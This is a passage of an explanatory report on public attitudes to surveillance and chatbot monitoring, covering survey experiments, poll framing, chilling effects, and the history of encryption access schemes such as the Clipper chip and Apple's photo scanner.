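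The type of threat mattered more than any other factor, but it explained only 3.9 per cent of the variation in ratings. People were most willing to accept data collection against a terrorist attack, followed by a cyberattack on the electricity network, the theft of trade secrets, and disinformation. They objected most to hacking a device, then to tapping an internet connection. They preferred that data be collected from a few people rather than thousands, and that the service destroy whatever it did not need.

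People's general attitudes explained about twice as much of their acceptance as all the scenario details combined. Trust in institutions and in the service's competence raised acceptance. Trust that the service follows the rules and trust that it is properly supervised had no clear effect of their own, which suggests that a watchdog alone may not win public acceptance. However, people who trust the service in one respect usually trust it in the others too, so the experiment may understate the value of supervision.

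### Fear during the pandemic

Almost everyone faced the same trade-off during COVID-19. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) uses about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. At the start, an average of 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice some of their own rights during the crisis. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

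Alsan and colleagues tested in two ways whether fear was the cause. First, they used weekly changes in regional death rates, controlling for lockdowns and other policies. A rise of one standard deviation in worry about health made people 10.5 percentage points more likely to give up their own rights, and 12.9 points more likely to let the government relax privacy protections. Because deaths may affect opinion in ways other than through fear, they also ran an experiment in which they showed half of a separate sample pictures of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of how infections multiply. On this evidence, greater fear raised willingness to give up rights by 16 points.

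In the same experiment, people who had not seen the pictures would, on average, support tracking infected people's phones if it saved at least 49 of every 100 people who would otherwise die, and tracking everybody's phones if it saved at least 55. Greater fear lowered these thresholds by about 11 and 14 respectively. The gap between 49 and 55 is surprisingly small, since the second policy means monitoring vastly more people, but it fits Ziller and Helbling's finding that mentioning the whole population changed little.

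Alsan and colleagues suggest a simple model. Person *i* gives up liberty *j* when

*R*<sub>*i*</sub> > *c*<sub>*ij*</sub>

where *R* is the risk the person perceives and *c* is the level of risk at which that person would give up that liberty. Acceptance can fall because people feel safer or because they have come to value the liberty more, and the researchers did not try to separate the two. In an earlier version of the paper, Alsan and colleagues (2020) report that willingness changed during the pandemic while its sensitivity to perceived risk stayed about the same. If AI is similar, support for monitoring would jump after an attack and ebb as the fear did. A law passed during the jump would then have to survive on much weaker support, as would a contact-tracing app built for an emergency.

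In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to give up rights. So were Black Americans, even though COVID-19 hit them especially hard. Alsan and colleagues point out that these groups have few other ways to gain political power. Average acceptance may therefore hide objections from the people with most reason to expect officials to misuse a monitoring system.

### An experiment with ChatGPT users

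Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, come closer to AI monitoring. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared the user's own conversations with an outside organisation. The scenarios varied in seven respects at random:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, a government agency, an insurance company or a big technology company
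- the recipient's location: the United States, the European Union or China
- the purpose, such as improving AI products, personalising advertising, fighting terrorism or studying the risks of AI to society
- the conversations shared, such as all of them or only those about health
- whether the user had been asked for consent, merely told, or not told
- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether software had removed personal details

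Participants rated, on a 100-point scale, how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them. The table shows how the average rating changed with some of these factors. An asterisk marks the effects that Tran and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, rather than asked for consent | −4.2* | +2.4* |
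| User told, rather than asked for consent | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4* | +1.1 |
| Personal details left in | −2.0* | +2.3* |
| Purpose: fighting terrorism, rather than improving AI products | −1.4 | +0.5 |
| Purpose: studying AI risks, rather than improving AI products | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Recipient: government agency, rather than hospital | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Recipient: big technology company, rather than hospital | +1.3 | +0.2 |

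Consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details had small effects on people's judgements, while the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. For sharing all of a user's conversations with an American hospital to improve AI products, the model predicts an appropriateness rating of about 41 with all three safeguards and about 34 with none. Both ratings are on the disapproving side of the midpoint, so people still tended to object even with the safeguards in place.

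The finding on consent is also weaker than it sounds. Telling people about a practice made it about as acceptable as asking them did, and a scenario in which someone "asked for consent" leaves open whether the user agreed. People seem to object mostly to secrecy. Disclosure therefore has some value for a company, but it would be wrong to treat people's tolerance of a disclosed practice as their agreement to it.

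### Why the purpose made no difference

In this experiment, people did not rate monitoring as clearly more appropriate when its purpose was to study AI risks rather than improve a product. The likely range for the difference is about −1.7 to +2.5 points on the appropriateness scale, so any benefit is likely to be small. For fighting terrorism the range is −3.6 to +0.8, so that purpose may have lowered ratings.

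The study could have missed a real effect of purpose. The estimate for fighting terrorism is as large as the one for anonymity, but less certain, because each of the eight purposes appeared in only about an eighth of the scenarios. The random mixing also produced some odd combinations, such as an insurance company fighting terrorism. Nissenbaum's theory concerns the fit between recipient, purpose and information, so averaging over good and bad fits could hide the effect it predicts. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot isolate such complex combinations.

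Participants may also have skimmed. The median participant finished the whole survey in 17 and a half minutes, which leaves at most 35 seconds per scenario. Someone skimming would notice words like "not informed" more easily than which of eight purposes a scenario gave.

The Dutch experiment, in which the threat mattered most, suggests another explanation. There, an intelligence service had signs that someone was planning an attack, and preventing attacks is its job. The American experiment used only the phrase "fighting terrorism", without details. People may be more willing to accept surveillance when it addresses a specific danger and is done by a body that normally deals with that danger, while a general appeal to safety may have little or no effect. If so, OpenAI would gain more by describing the kinds of threats its reviewers have found than by repeating that it reviews chats to keep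 people safe. Neither experiment tested this directly.

Tran and colleagues recruited online, and their sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and college graduates than the American population, which limits how far the results generalize. Some of the published figures also contain errors. In the appropriateness results, for example, the numbers for China and the European Union repeat those for two of the recipients, so only the concern ratings can support the claim that people did not care which country received their chats. All the scenarios involved sharing chats with outsiders, so the experiment provides less evidence about review by the chatbot company's own staff.

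### Indifference or resignation

The same participants used ChatGPT for private matters despite worrying about privacy. More than four in five called chatbot conversations sensitive, and participants on average doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47 per cent had asked ChatGPT about health, 35 per cent about their finances and 27 per cent about their mental health.

One reading is that people don't really mind. They give up nothing by complaining in a survey, and their behaviour shows that they value the help more than the privacy. In a well-known experiment, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker offered students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a free pizza for their friends' email addresses. With the offer, many more students handed over the addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

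The other reading is that people mind surveillance but have given up resisting it. In 2015, the communication researchers Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper surveyed 1,506 American adults for *The Tradeoff Fallacy*. They classed 58 per cent as resigned, meaning that these people wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept having little. Only a small minority thought it was fair for a company to collect information without their knowledge in return for a discount. Draper and Turow argued in 2019 that companies encourage this resignation with vague policies, confusing settings and reassuring language, because people who expect to lose do not bother to resist.

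Continued use is consistent with both readings, so it doesn't show which is right. A better test is to make refusal easy and see whether people refuse. Apple did this in 2021, when it made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. About a quarter of users agreed, according to the analytics firm Flurry. The same people had allowed the tracking for years while the setting to stop it was harder to find, so for most of them, their earlier use was poor evidence of consent.

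Tran and colleagues also asked whether people would trade access to their data for a chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. On average, people refused access to their email, search history or devices but would allow access to their chatbot history. This could mean that sharing chats bothers people less than the sensitivity ratings suggest, or that they saw little point in withholding what the company already had. The offer was also hypothetical, whereas the MIT students were offered real pizza.

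In Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?*, the political scientist Genia Kostka says that people may accept facial recognition partly out of resignation, since many feel helpless against government surveillance. A poll that asks only whether people accept monitoring would count resigned people as supporters. Also asking whether they would stop it if they could would help to separate the two groups.

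Chatbots also get people to reveal personal information. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Most did not think the chatbot cared about them, but its detailed understanding and usefulness still led them to reveal more than they otherwise would have. Twenty-one interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a person who decides to ask about a rash can end up describing their marriage without ever having decided to tell a company about it.

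The evidence suggests that many people accept surveillance out of resignation and some out of indifference, and that convenience encourages both groups to accept it. In each case, people's use of a service shows that they want it, but it doesn't show that they consent to being monitored. Hume similarly argued that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

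### Chilling effects

People who mind being monitored may keep using a service but avoid certain subjects, which researchers call a chilling effect. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about the US National Security Agency's surveillance of the internet, leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014.

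Penney compared the level and trend of monthly views before and after the leaks. Views had been rising, but in June 2013 they dropped suddenly, by roughly 20 to 30 per cent depending on the comparison, and then kept falling. Other sets of Wikipedia articles did not show the same change. Reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is legal and usually innocent, so if fear caused the drop, most of the readers it deterred had no reason to stay away.

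Critics question whether that condition holds. Penney had only 17 monthly totals from before the leaks and 15 from after. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised traffic just before the leaks, which would make an ordinary decline look sudden. The figures also left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site at a time when readers were moving to phones. The comparison articles should have lost readers to phones too, which partly answers that objection, but they can't fully correct for the effect of terrorism news. Page views also don't show why people stayed away.

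Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller effect in Google searches. After June 2013, people searched less for terms that raters had judged likely to get someone into trouble with the US government. Two imperfect studies of different services make a chilling effect more believable, though its size remains uncertain. People can also look things up elsewhere, and those who do lose less than the fall in traffic suggests.

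A comparable study of chatbots would be easy to design. It would test whether people asked ChatGPT fewer questions about violence or suicide after OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police. Only OpenAI could answer this, because it does not publish the necessary data as Wikipedia does. The answer would matter for safety as well as privacy, because a person who stops mentioning suicidal thoughts to a chatbot will not see its advice to call a helpline.

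### Low trust in companies and government

AI companies begin with little goodwill. In a July 2026 poll in contested American congressional districts, 23 per cent of people viewed them favourably and 65 per cent unfavourably (Navigator Research, *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It*, 2026). The same share agreed that AI chief executives belong to a "corrupt elite" that profits from harmful products, although that wording encourages agreement. Individual technology leaders do poorly too. In a national survey in June 2026, 8 per cent viewed Peter Thiel favourably and 23 per cent unfavourably, while most had no opinion of him.

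Navigator is a progressive polling project that tests political messages, and it polled contested districts rather than the whole country, but a 42-point gap is too large to be explained by those limits. In its national survey of December 2025, 77 per cent of Americans said they used AI and 70 per cent were concerned about its growing use. The two groups must overlap heavily, which is another reason not to count users as supporters.

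Few Americans trust the government either. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 17 per cent trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. Navigator Research reports that people want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it. When American leaders asked for new powers after the attacks of 2001, a majority of the public trusted them. A government that asked for similar powers after an AI disaster might have much less trust to begin with, and Davis and Silver's results suggest that fear would then do less to increase public support for those powers.

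Direct polling on the monitoring of AI companies or their users still seems to be rare. Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, studied the related question of whether people in the United States and six European countries support the use of AI by armies and the police. The best predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society, ahead of views on war or on lethal autonomous weapons. Jungherr reports a similar pattern for police uses, which included live facial recognition and the monitoring of public spaces. If people judge automated surveillance partly by how they feel about AI in general, the AI industry's unpopularity may reduce support for classifiers that scan chats.

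Distrust of AI companies probably helps the case for compute monitoring and outside inspection, which put the companies under scrutiny, but it hurts the case for conversation logging, where the companies do the watching. Police referrals are even harder to defend to a distrustful public, because users have to trust the company to read their chats fairly and the government to act sensibly on what it receives. Identity checks also require trust in a contractor that many users have never heard of.

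A new independent body given the job would also have to earn trust, and trust in oversight had no clear effect of its own in the Dutch experiment. Narrower coverage, better security and the deletion of irrelevant data did raise acceptance in the European experiments. These measures also leave less for anyone to misuse, so people don't need to trust those doing the monitoring as much.

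## How wording and framing change public support

The way a poll describes surveillance can change public support for it by 20 points or more. Political scientists call this framing, and it happens because different descriptions of the same measure bring different considerations to mind. "Scanning chats to prevent school shootings" may make people think of murdered children, while "letting a company read your chats" may make them think of their own secrets, though both phrases could describe the same software.

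### Why a description changes the answer

In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

*A* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …

Each *v* is a person's rating of the measure on one consideration, such as safety, and each *w* is the weight that consideration has in the person's mind at the time. The weights add up to 1. Suppose someone gives chat scanning +6 for safety and −4 for privacy. With equal weights, the total is +1, which is mild support. A reminder of an attack might raise the safety weight to 0.7, making the total +3. News of a leak might instead lower the safety weight to 0.3, making the total −1. The person would then oppose scanning, even though their ratings for safety and privacy hadn't changed.

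Most framing experiments show people only one side of an argument, whereas in a real political dispute they hear both. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) also tested what happens when people hear both sides, using a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's wish to hold a rally. Equally strong frames largely cancelled each other out, but a strong frame still beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often.

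The effects of a single frame also tend to fade. One experiment in Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) was about the Patriot Act, the American security law of 2001. When people received opposing arguments some time apart, most gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had worn off. People who had thought carefully about the first argument were more likely to stick to it. A poll taken just after an attack or a leak may therefore mostly reflect the argument people heard last.

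### Pew's experiment on phone and email records

In June 2013, within about a week of the first stories from Edward Snowden's documents, American pollsters got contradictory results. The Los Angeles Times article *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013) reports that 37 per cent told Gallup they approved of federal efforts to "compile telephone call logs and Internet communications", while 53 per cent disapproved. The Pew Research Center and the Washington Post found 56 per cent in favour of much the same surveillance.

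Pew's question mentioned secret court orders and said the purpose was to investigate terrorism. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* points out that Pew had just asked people whether investigating terrorist threats mattered more than privacy, and they had said yes by 62 per cent to 34. Anyone who had just said yes would seem inconsistent if they then called the programme unacceptable.

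The following month Pew tested the wording properly. As the Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) explains, interviewers telephoned 2,002 adults and asked whether they would favour or oppose a government programme. They varied four things at random:

- whether the government would collect metadata, such as times and phone numbers, or the content of calls and emails
- whether it would monitor phone calls or emails
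- whether the question included the words "with court approval"
- whether it included the words "as part of anti-terrorism efforts"

This made 16 possible descriptions, and each person heard one.

Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. Each comparison had about 1,000 people on each side, so each figure could be off by roughly 4 points, and the experiment doesn't show that courts matter more than terrorism. Support was almost the same whether the question mentioned phone calls or emails. It was higher for metadata than for content, but Pew did not publish a separate figure for that difference. Support ranged from 16 per cent for collecting content, when the question mentioned neither courts nor terrorism, to 41 per cent for collecting metadata with court approval to fight terrorism. If the effects simply add up, metadata accounts for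 the remaining 4 points of that 25-point gap, but this estimate is rough because only about 250 people heard each of the two descriptions.

A small effect for metadata would be awkward for supporters of compute monitoring, who stress that the government would see usage records and not content. The result for courts is more encouraging for them. It may not conflict with the Dutch experiment, in which trust in supervision had no clear effect of its own, because that experiment compared people with different levels of trust, whereas Pew changed what people heard. The words "with court approval" may reassure people who would never have thought about supervision unprompted. But the court that approved the collection of Americans' phone records sat in secret and normally heard only the government's side, and nobody knows how many of the 12 points would remain if respondents were told this.

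More people opposed than favoured the programme under every description in the experiment. Yet in a separate Pew survey that summer, 50 per cent approved of the government collecting phone and internet data to fight terrorism, and 44 per cent disapproved. Pew attributes this to the experiment asking about something the government might do, while the survey asked about something it was already doing. That is plausible, but the wording also differed. The experiment's questionnaire, in the Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), described the government collecting data from "nearly all" calls or emails, a phrase missing from the survey's question. If Pew is right, a government gains support by starting a programme in secret and letting the public judge it afterwards, which is similar to Hume's point about usurpers.

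### Three polls about one iPhone

In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and three pollsters asked Americans about the dispute within days of each other.

| Pollster | What the question added | Apple should help | Apple should refuse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
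| YouGov | A judge had ordered Apple to help | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Pew | One argument from each side | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Apple's reasons for refusing | 35% | 46% | 20% |

YouGov's question, which the Los Angeles Times' *Whether Apple or FBI is winning the PR war* (2016) prints in full, referred to a phone "that a judge has ordered Apple to help unlock". The question gave no reason for Apple to refuse, so anyone who sided with Apple had to be willing to say that a company should defy a judge. The Reuters/Ipsos question, in Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016), mentioned the court order but gave no argument for it, while including Apple's fear of "opening the door for hackers" and of having to help in later cases unrelated to national security.

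The Pew Research Center came closest to balanced wording. In its *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus* (2016), respondents heard, in random order, that the phone was "an important part" of the FBI's investigation and that unlocking it "could compromise the security of other users' information". But WGBH (2016) noted that Pew asked whether Apple should unlock the phone, whereas the court wanted Apple to help the FBI get round a feature that would erase the data after ten wrong passwords. Respondents could reasonably see these as different requests, since the second leaves the FBI to guess the password.

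Wording probably explains most of the 28-point gap in support for the FBI, but these polls can't prove it as Pew's 2013 experiment could, because Pew telephoned people, Ipsos used online panels, and nobody assigned the questions at random. The Ipsos poll alone provides better evidence, because the same sample answered differently worded questions. Respondents backed Apple by 46 per cent to 35, but also agreed, by 46 per cent to 42, that the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones to protect against terror threats. Some seem more willing to accept searches of "Americans" than of themselves, since only 31 per cent would give up the privacy of their own email to help foil foreign terrorist plots, and only 25 per cent would give up the privacy of their text messages.

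iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* concludes that neither poll in its title can be trusted to show what Americans really thought. That goes a little too far. Pew found that 24 per cent had heard nothing about the case and another 36 per cent only a little, so many people had no settled opinion for a pollster to find. The three results are more useful as a range, showing how far support might move depending on whose argument reached people.

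### Who commissions the question

In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring online services to scan private messages for child abuse material, and polls on such scanning show a similar split. In a 2021 YouGov survey of ten EU countries, commissioned by the Pirate Party politician Patrick Breyer and other opponents of scanning, 72 per cent opposed automatic searches of everyone's private messages. The Commission's 2023 Eurobarometer survey found large majorities in favour of requiring online services to detect child abuse.

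Each sponsor asked about the part of the plan that suited it. The opponents' question emphasised the search of everybody's messages. Eurobarometer's questions emphasised the protection of children, and critics complained that they mentioned benefits but no drawbacks, such as false accusations. Part of the gap may also come from the two years between the surveys, or from the choice of countries. Still, a person could consistently have answered yes to the Commission and no to Breyer if they wanted services to find abusers but not to search everyone's messages. Since software can't find abuse in a message without checking it, a pollster would have to mention both the protection of children and the search of everyone's messages in one question to learn which mattered more to that person.

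### Polls on reporting chatbot users

The same problem affects the polls on whether AI companies should report users to the police. In March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadian adults about people who use a chatbot to "discuss illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". Its report, Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), gives these results:

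| Should the law require companies to report this? | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, even if it is only potentially illegal | 32% |
| Yes, but only if it is illegal | 45% |
| No | 9% |
| Unsure | 15% |

The institute adds the first two rows together and says that three-quarters want companies to report "users breaking law". The sum is right, but a reviewer reading a chat rarely knows that someone has broken the law and can usually only suspect it. Just 32 per cent clearly supported reporting on suspicion.

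The 45 per cent are harder to interpret. Discussing a crime is usually legal, and "illegal" covers acts as different as murder and paying a builder in cash to avoid tax. Violent fantasies like those in the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account may break no law. If their answer is taken literally, then, these respondents did not ask for a report in the case that prompted the question. Many of them probably did want one, since the question began with "situations like this".

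The Logic's survey of its own subscribers also produced a total of 77 per cent. El Shennawy (2026), in *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*, describes the question as about "suspected imminent violence", but the wording in the chart beside the article is only "suspected violence". The difference matters because OpenAI's staff had not considered the danger in the Tumbler Ridge case imminent, so a law requiring companies to report only imminent violence might not have changed their decision.

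Support was 32 per cent when the question mentioned potential illegality and 77 per cent when it mentioned violence, but the wording may not explain the difference, because the surveys also used different samples. Angus Reid weighted its sample to resemble the Canadian adult population. The Logic's respondents were readers of a business publication who chose to take part, and it did not say how many there were.

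Angus Reid's figures show how much the sample could matter. Among men aged 18 to 34, 17 per cent wanted companies to report even potentially illegal discussions, compared with 46 per cent of women aged 55 and over. Including those who wanted only illegal discussions reported, the totals were 64 per cent of the young men and 87 per cent of the older women. Survey results could therefore differ by 23 points on identical wording, depending on who was asked. If younger people use chatbots more, as seems likely, a national average also gives considerable weight to people whose conversations the rule would seldom affect.

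A pollster could isolate the effect of the wording by asking a random half of one representative sample about "potentially illegal" discussions and the other half about "suspected imminent violence". The 32 and 45 per cent figures come from a single sample, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. But all respondents saw both options together, and some may have chosen "if it's illegal" because it looked like the moderate answer.

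Neither question mentioned that companies have to check everyone's conversations to find the few worth reporting, or that some reports would be wrong. One of The Logic's readers was nonetheless uneasy about companies deciding what counts as a suspected threat, and another doubted that the government could handle all the reports. Fewer than 1 per cent of the readers "greatly" trusted technology companies to protect their personal information, so many who supported the duty to report must have distrusted the companies that would carry it out.

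### Broad support for AI safety

Large majorities of Americans support AI safety rules in general. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 American adults in late September 2026, 91 per cent thought it important to set up guardrails for AI and 81 per cent put safety before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73 per cent that month saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

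"Guardrails" could mean anything from a test before a model's release to a passport check for every user. In a Gallup poll, large majorities of both parties wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, but Gallup acknowledges that the poll "did not explore which specific AI rules Americans support maintaining". Many people would also take "data security" to mean that companies should collect less about them.

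Pollsters who name specific rules have mostly asked about duties on companies. In July, 89 per cent of respondents supported making companies publish safety-test results, the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems, and 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one (Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026)). These results strengthen the case for outside inspection of AI laboratories. They are little guide to public support for conversation logging or identity checks, which affect users. Poll questions that name either one seem to be rare.

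Support also depends on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. The standards were described as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the other option left all responsibility with users, which few people would choose. The result shows that voters want someone to deal with these dangers, but it doesn't show what monitoring they would accept.

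Quinnipiac's figures suggest why it would be a mistake to treat this support as permission for companies to monitor users. In the same poll, 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone who didn't want guardrails was among those 74 per cent, the overlap between the two groups must be at least

91 + 74 − 100 = 65 per cent.

About two-thirds of Americans want guardrails and distrust the people who run AI companies. Some of them might accept those companies reading their chats as a worthwhile tradeoff, but many were presumably thinking of rules that restrain the companies.

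People can also support an aim and reject a particular way of pursuing it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent agreed that staying ahead of China in AI was important, but the pollsters did not establish how people would choose between that and safety. Most people will endorse every good thing they are asked about if the questions come one at a time. Telling an interviewer that AI should be safe is also not consent to chat logging, which would require people to know about the logging and be free to refuse it.

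### What a fair question would state

A fairer question about chat monitoring would include at least six details: whom it targets, what data it collects, how long anyone keeps them, who oversees it, how often it goes wrong and what the alternative is. It might read:

"A new law would require chatbot companies to use software to check every user's conversations for signs of planned violence. Staff would read the conversations the software flags, keep them for two years and report serious threats to the police. An independent inspector would review a sample of the staff's decisions. The staff would report about eleven harmless people for each dangerous person they report, and would miss some dangerous people. Without this law, each company would decide for itself what to check and report. Would you support or oppose the law?"

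The figure of eleven comes from the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users. The companies do not publish their actual error rates, so a real pollster would have to obtain them or tell respondents that nobody outside the companies knows them.

In the European experiments, people's answers changed with some of these details, such as whom a system covers and whether it keeps irrelevant data. The alternative matters because people can't judge whether monitoring is necessary if they can choose only between monitoring and doing nothing. A second version of the question could therefore offer a narrower law, under which companies would check conversations only for help with mass-casualty weapons.

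Even accurate figures can mislead. If software wrongly flags a million out of a billion harmless users, a pollster could make it sound reliable by saying that it correctly clears 99.9 per cent of them, or reckless by giving the number it flags. The pollster could instead give each version to half the sample and publish both results. If support was similar in both halves, that would be good evidence of a settled opinion.

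People skim long questions, as some of Tran and colleagues' participants may have done. Interviewers could instead give the details one at a time and record when people change their minds. They could also ask the same people again a few weeks later, because Chong and Druckman found that the effects of a single argument fade. Support that lasted through both would be much stronger evidence of public acceptance than any of the 2026 polls, though a majority in a survey still can't consent on behalf of the people who said no.

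## Public resistance to weakening encryption

Most AI companies can read what people type to their chatbots, but WhatsApp and Signal cannot read the messages they carry, because end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient do so. Since the 1990s governments, and on one occasion Apple, have proposed ways to check or recover encrypted material for public safety. Cryptographers, companies and civil-liberties groups strongly opposed most of these plans. This opposition is better evidence of how a monitoring plan can fail than of what the average voter thinks about it.

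### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to prevent anyone except the American government from listening in. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. Nobody had to use the chip, but the government planned to buy Clipper phones itself and to make them easier to export than rival products.

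Each chip had its own identity number and secret key. The government would split the key into two parts and give them to separate agencies, so that neither could use it alone. At the start of a call, the phones agreed on a temporary key. The chip then sent out a packet containing the temporary key, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the identity number and a checksum, a short number that detects errors. Police with a warrant would read the identity number, collect both parts of the chip's key and unlock the temporary one. To stop people from tampering with the packet, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the checksum was correct.

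Civil-liberties groups objected that people should not have to leave their encryption keys with the government. Cryptographers complained that outsiders could not check the encryption method because the NSA had classified it, and computer companies expected foreign customers to avoid products that the US government could decrypt. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip after hearing it described, though the result may have depended heavily on the description.

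That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip might not even help the police. The checksum was 16 bits long, which allows 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 values, so a made-up packet had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze's equipment could test a packet in about 38 milliseconds. Finding one that passed therefore took, on average, about

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

The receiving chip would accept the forgery, but police who opened it would find nonsense. A 42-minute wait rules this out for most phone calls, but not for email or stored files, which the NSA meant to protect with a related chip. The flaw made the plan less suitable for its purpose, because criminals could use the NSA's encryption without giving the government access. It did not expose innocent callers.

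Few people outside government bought the phones, and by 1996 the administration had given up on the chip. It kept using export rules to promote key escrow in software, then largely lifted those rules in 2000. Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway, since people could already download strong encryption software that had no spare key.

### The argument against spare keys

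In 2014 Apple and WhatsApp began to encrypt more of their users' data by default, and police again asked for access. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve colleagues, including Blaze, examines what would happen if companies had to provide it.

One argument against weakening encryption is that it would make stolen keys more damaging. Many services create new keys constantly and delete the old ones, so someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read last month's messages. A service that must be able to give police those messages has to keep the old keys or encrypt copies of them with a master key. Anyone who steals the master key can then read all the messages those keys protect. Services often use the same key to encrypt a message and to check that nobody has altered it, so the thief could also forge messages.

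Somebody has to guard the master key while using it for thousands of police forces at short notice, and frequent use makes a key harder to protect. An access system also makes software more complicated, which creates more places for mistakes. Abelson and colleagues give the example of unknown intruders who used a Greek phone network's built-in wiretapping functions in 2004 and 2005 to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. Finally, if a company can give access to the United States, China can demand the same.

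Safe access may still be possible, but Abelson and colleagues conclude that nobody has described a system for it in enough detail for others to examine, and that governments should do so before they legislate. Supporters of access rightly reply that Apple already protects some extremely valuable keys, such as those that approve its software updates, but Apple doesn't have to use those keys every time a police force has a warrant. More recent events have favoured the critics. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

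### Apple's photo scanner

Client-side scanning checks files or messages on the user's own device before they are encrypted, so it needs no master key. In August 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind for photos that American users were about to upload to iCloud, its online storage service.

The phone would turn each photo into a short number, called a hash, that stays the same if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. It would compare this hash with those of known child abuse images, using a method that hid the known hashes and the result from the phone's owner. Each photo would then go to iCloud with an encrypted "safety voucher". Apple could not open any vouchers until about 30 photos in an account had matched. Its staff would then review small copies of those photos and report confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such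 reports in the United States.

A technique called secret sharing enforced the threshold. The key to an account's vouchers was the number *k* in an equation of the form

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>29</sub>*x*<sup>29</sup>

and each matching photo gave Apple one point on the curve. Thirty points determine the curve, and so reveal *k*, just as two points determine a straight line. With 29 points, every value of *k* remains possible.

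Apple said it had less than a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account. It assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match by accident. Someone with 100,000 photos would then expect 0.1 false matches, and would almost never reach the 30 needed to flag an account. But an attacker can cause matches deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted an early version of the hashing software from Apple's operating system, and researchers had used it to produce different pictures with the same hash. An attacker could send such pictures to someone to get that person's account flagged. Apple replied that the version was not final, and that a second check on its servers and the human reviewers would catch fakes.

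More than 90 civil-society organisations asked Apple to drop the plan. They worried mainly that governments would demand that Apple add other images, such as protest posters. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only hashes supplied by child-protection groups under at least two different governments. The second promise would have made it harder for one government to tamper with the list. The promise to refuse was weaker, because it depended on Apple's willingness to defy the law in countries where it sells phones.

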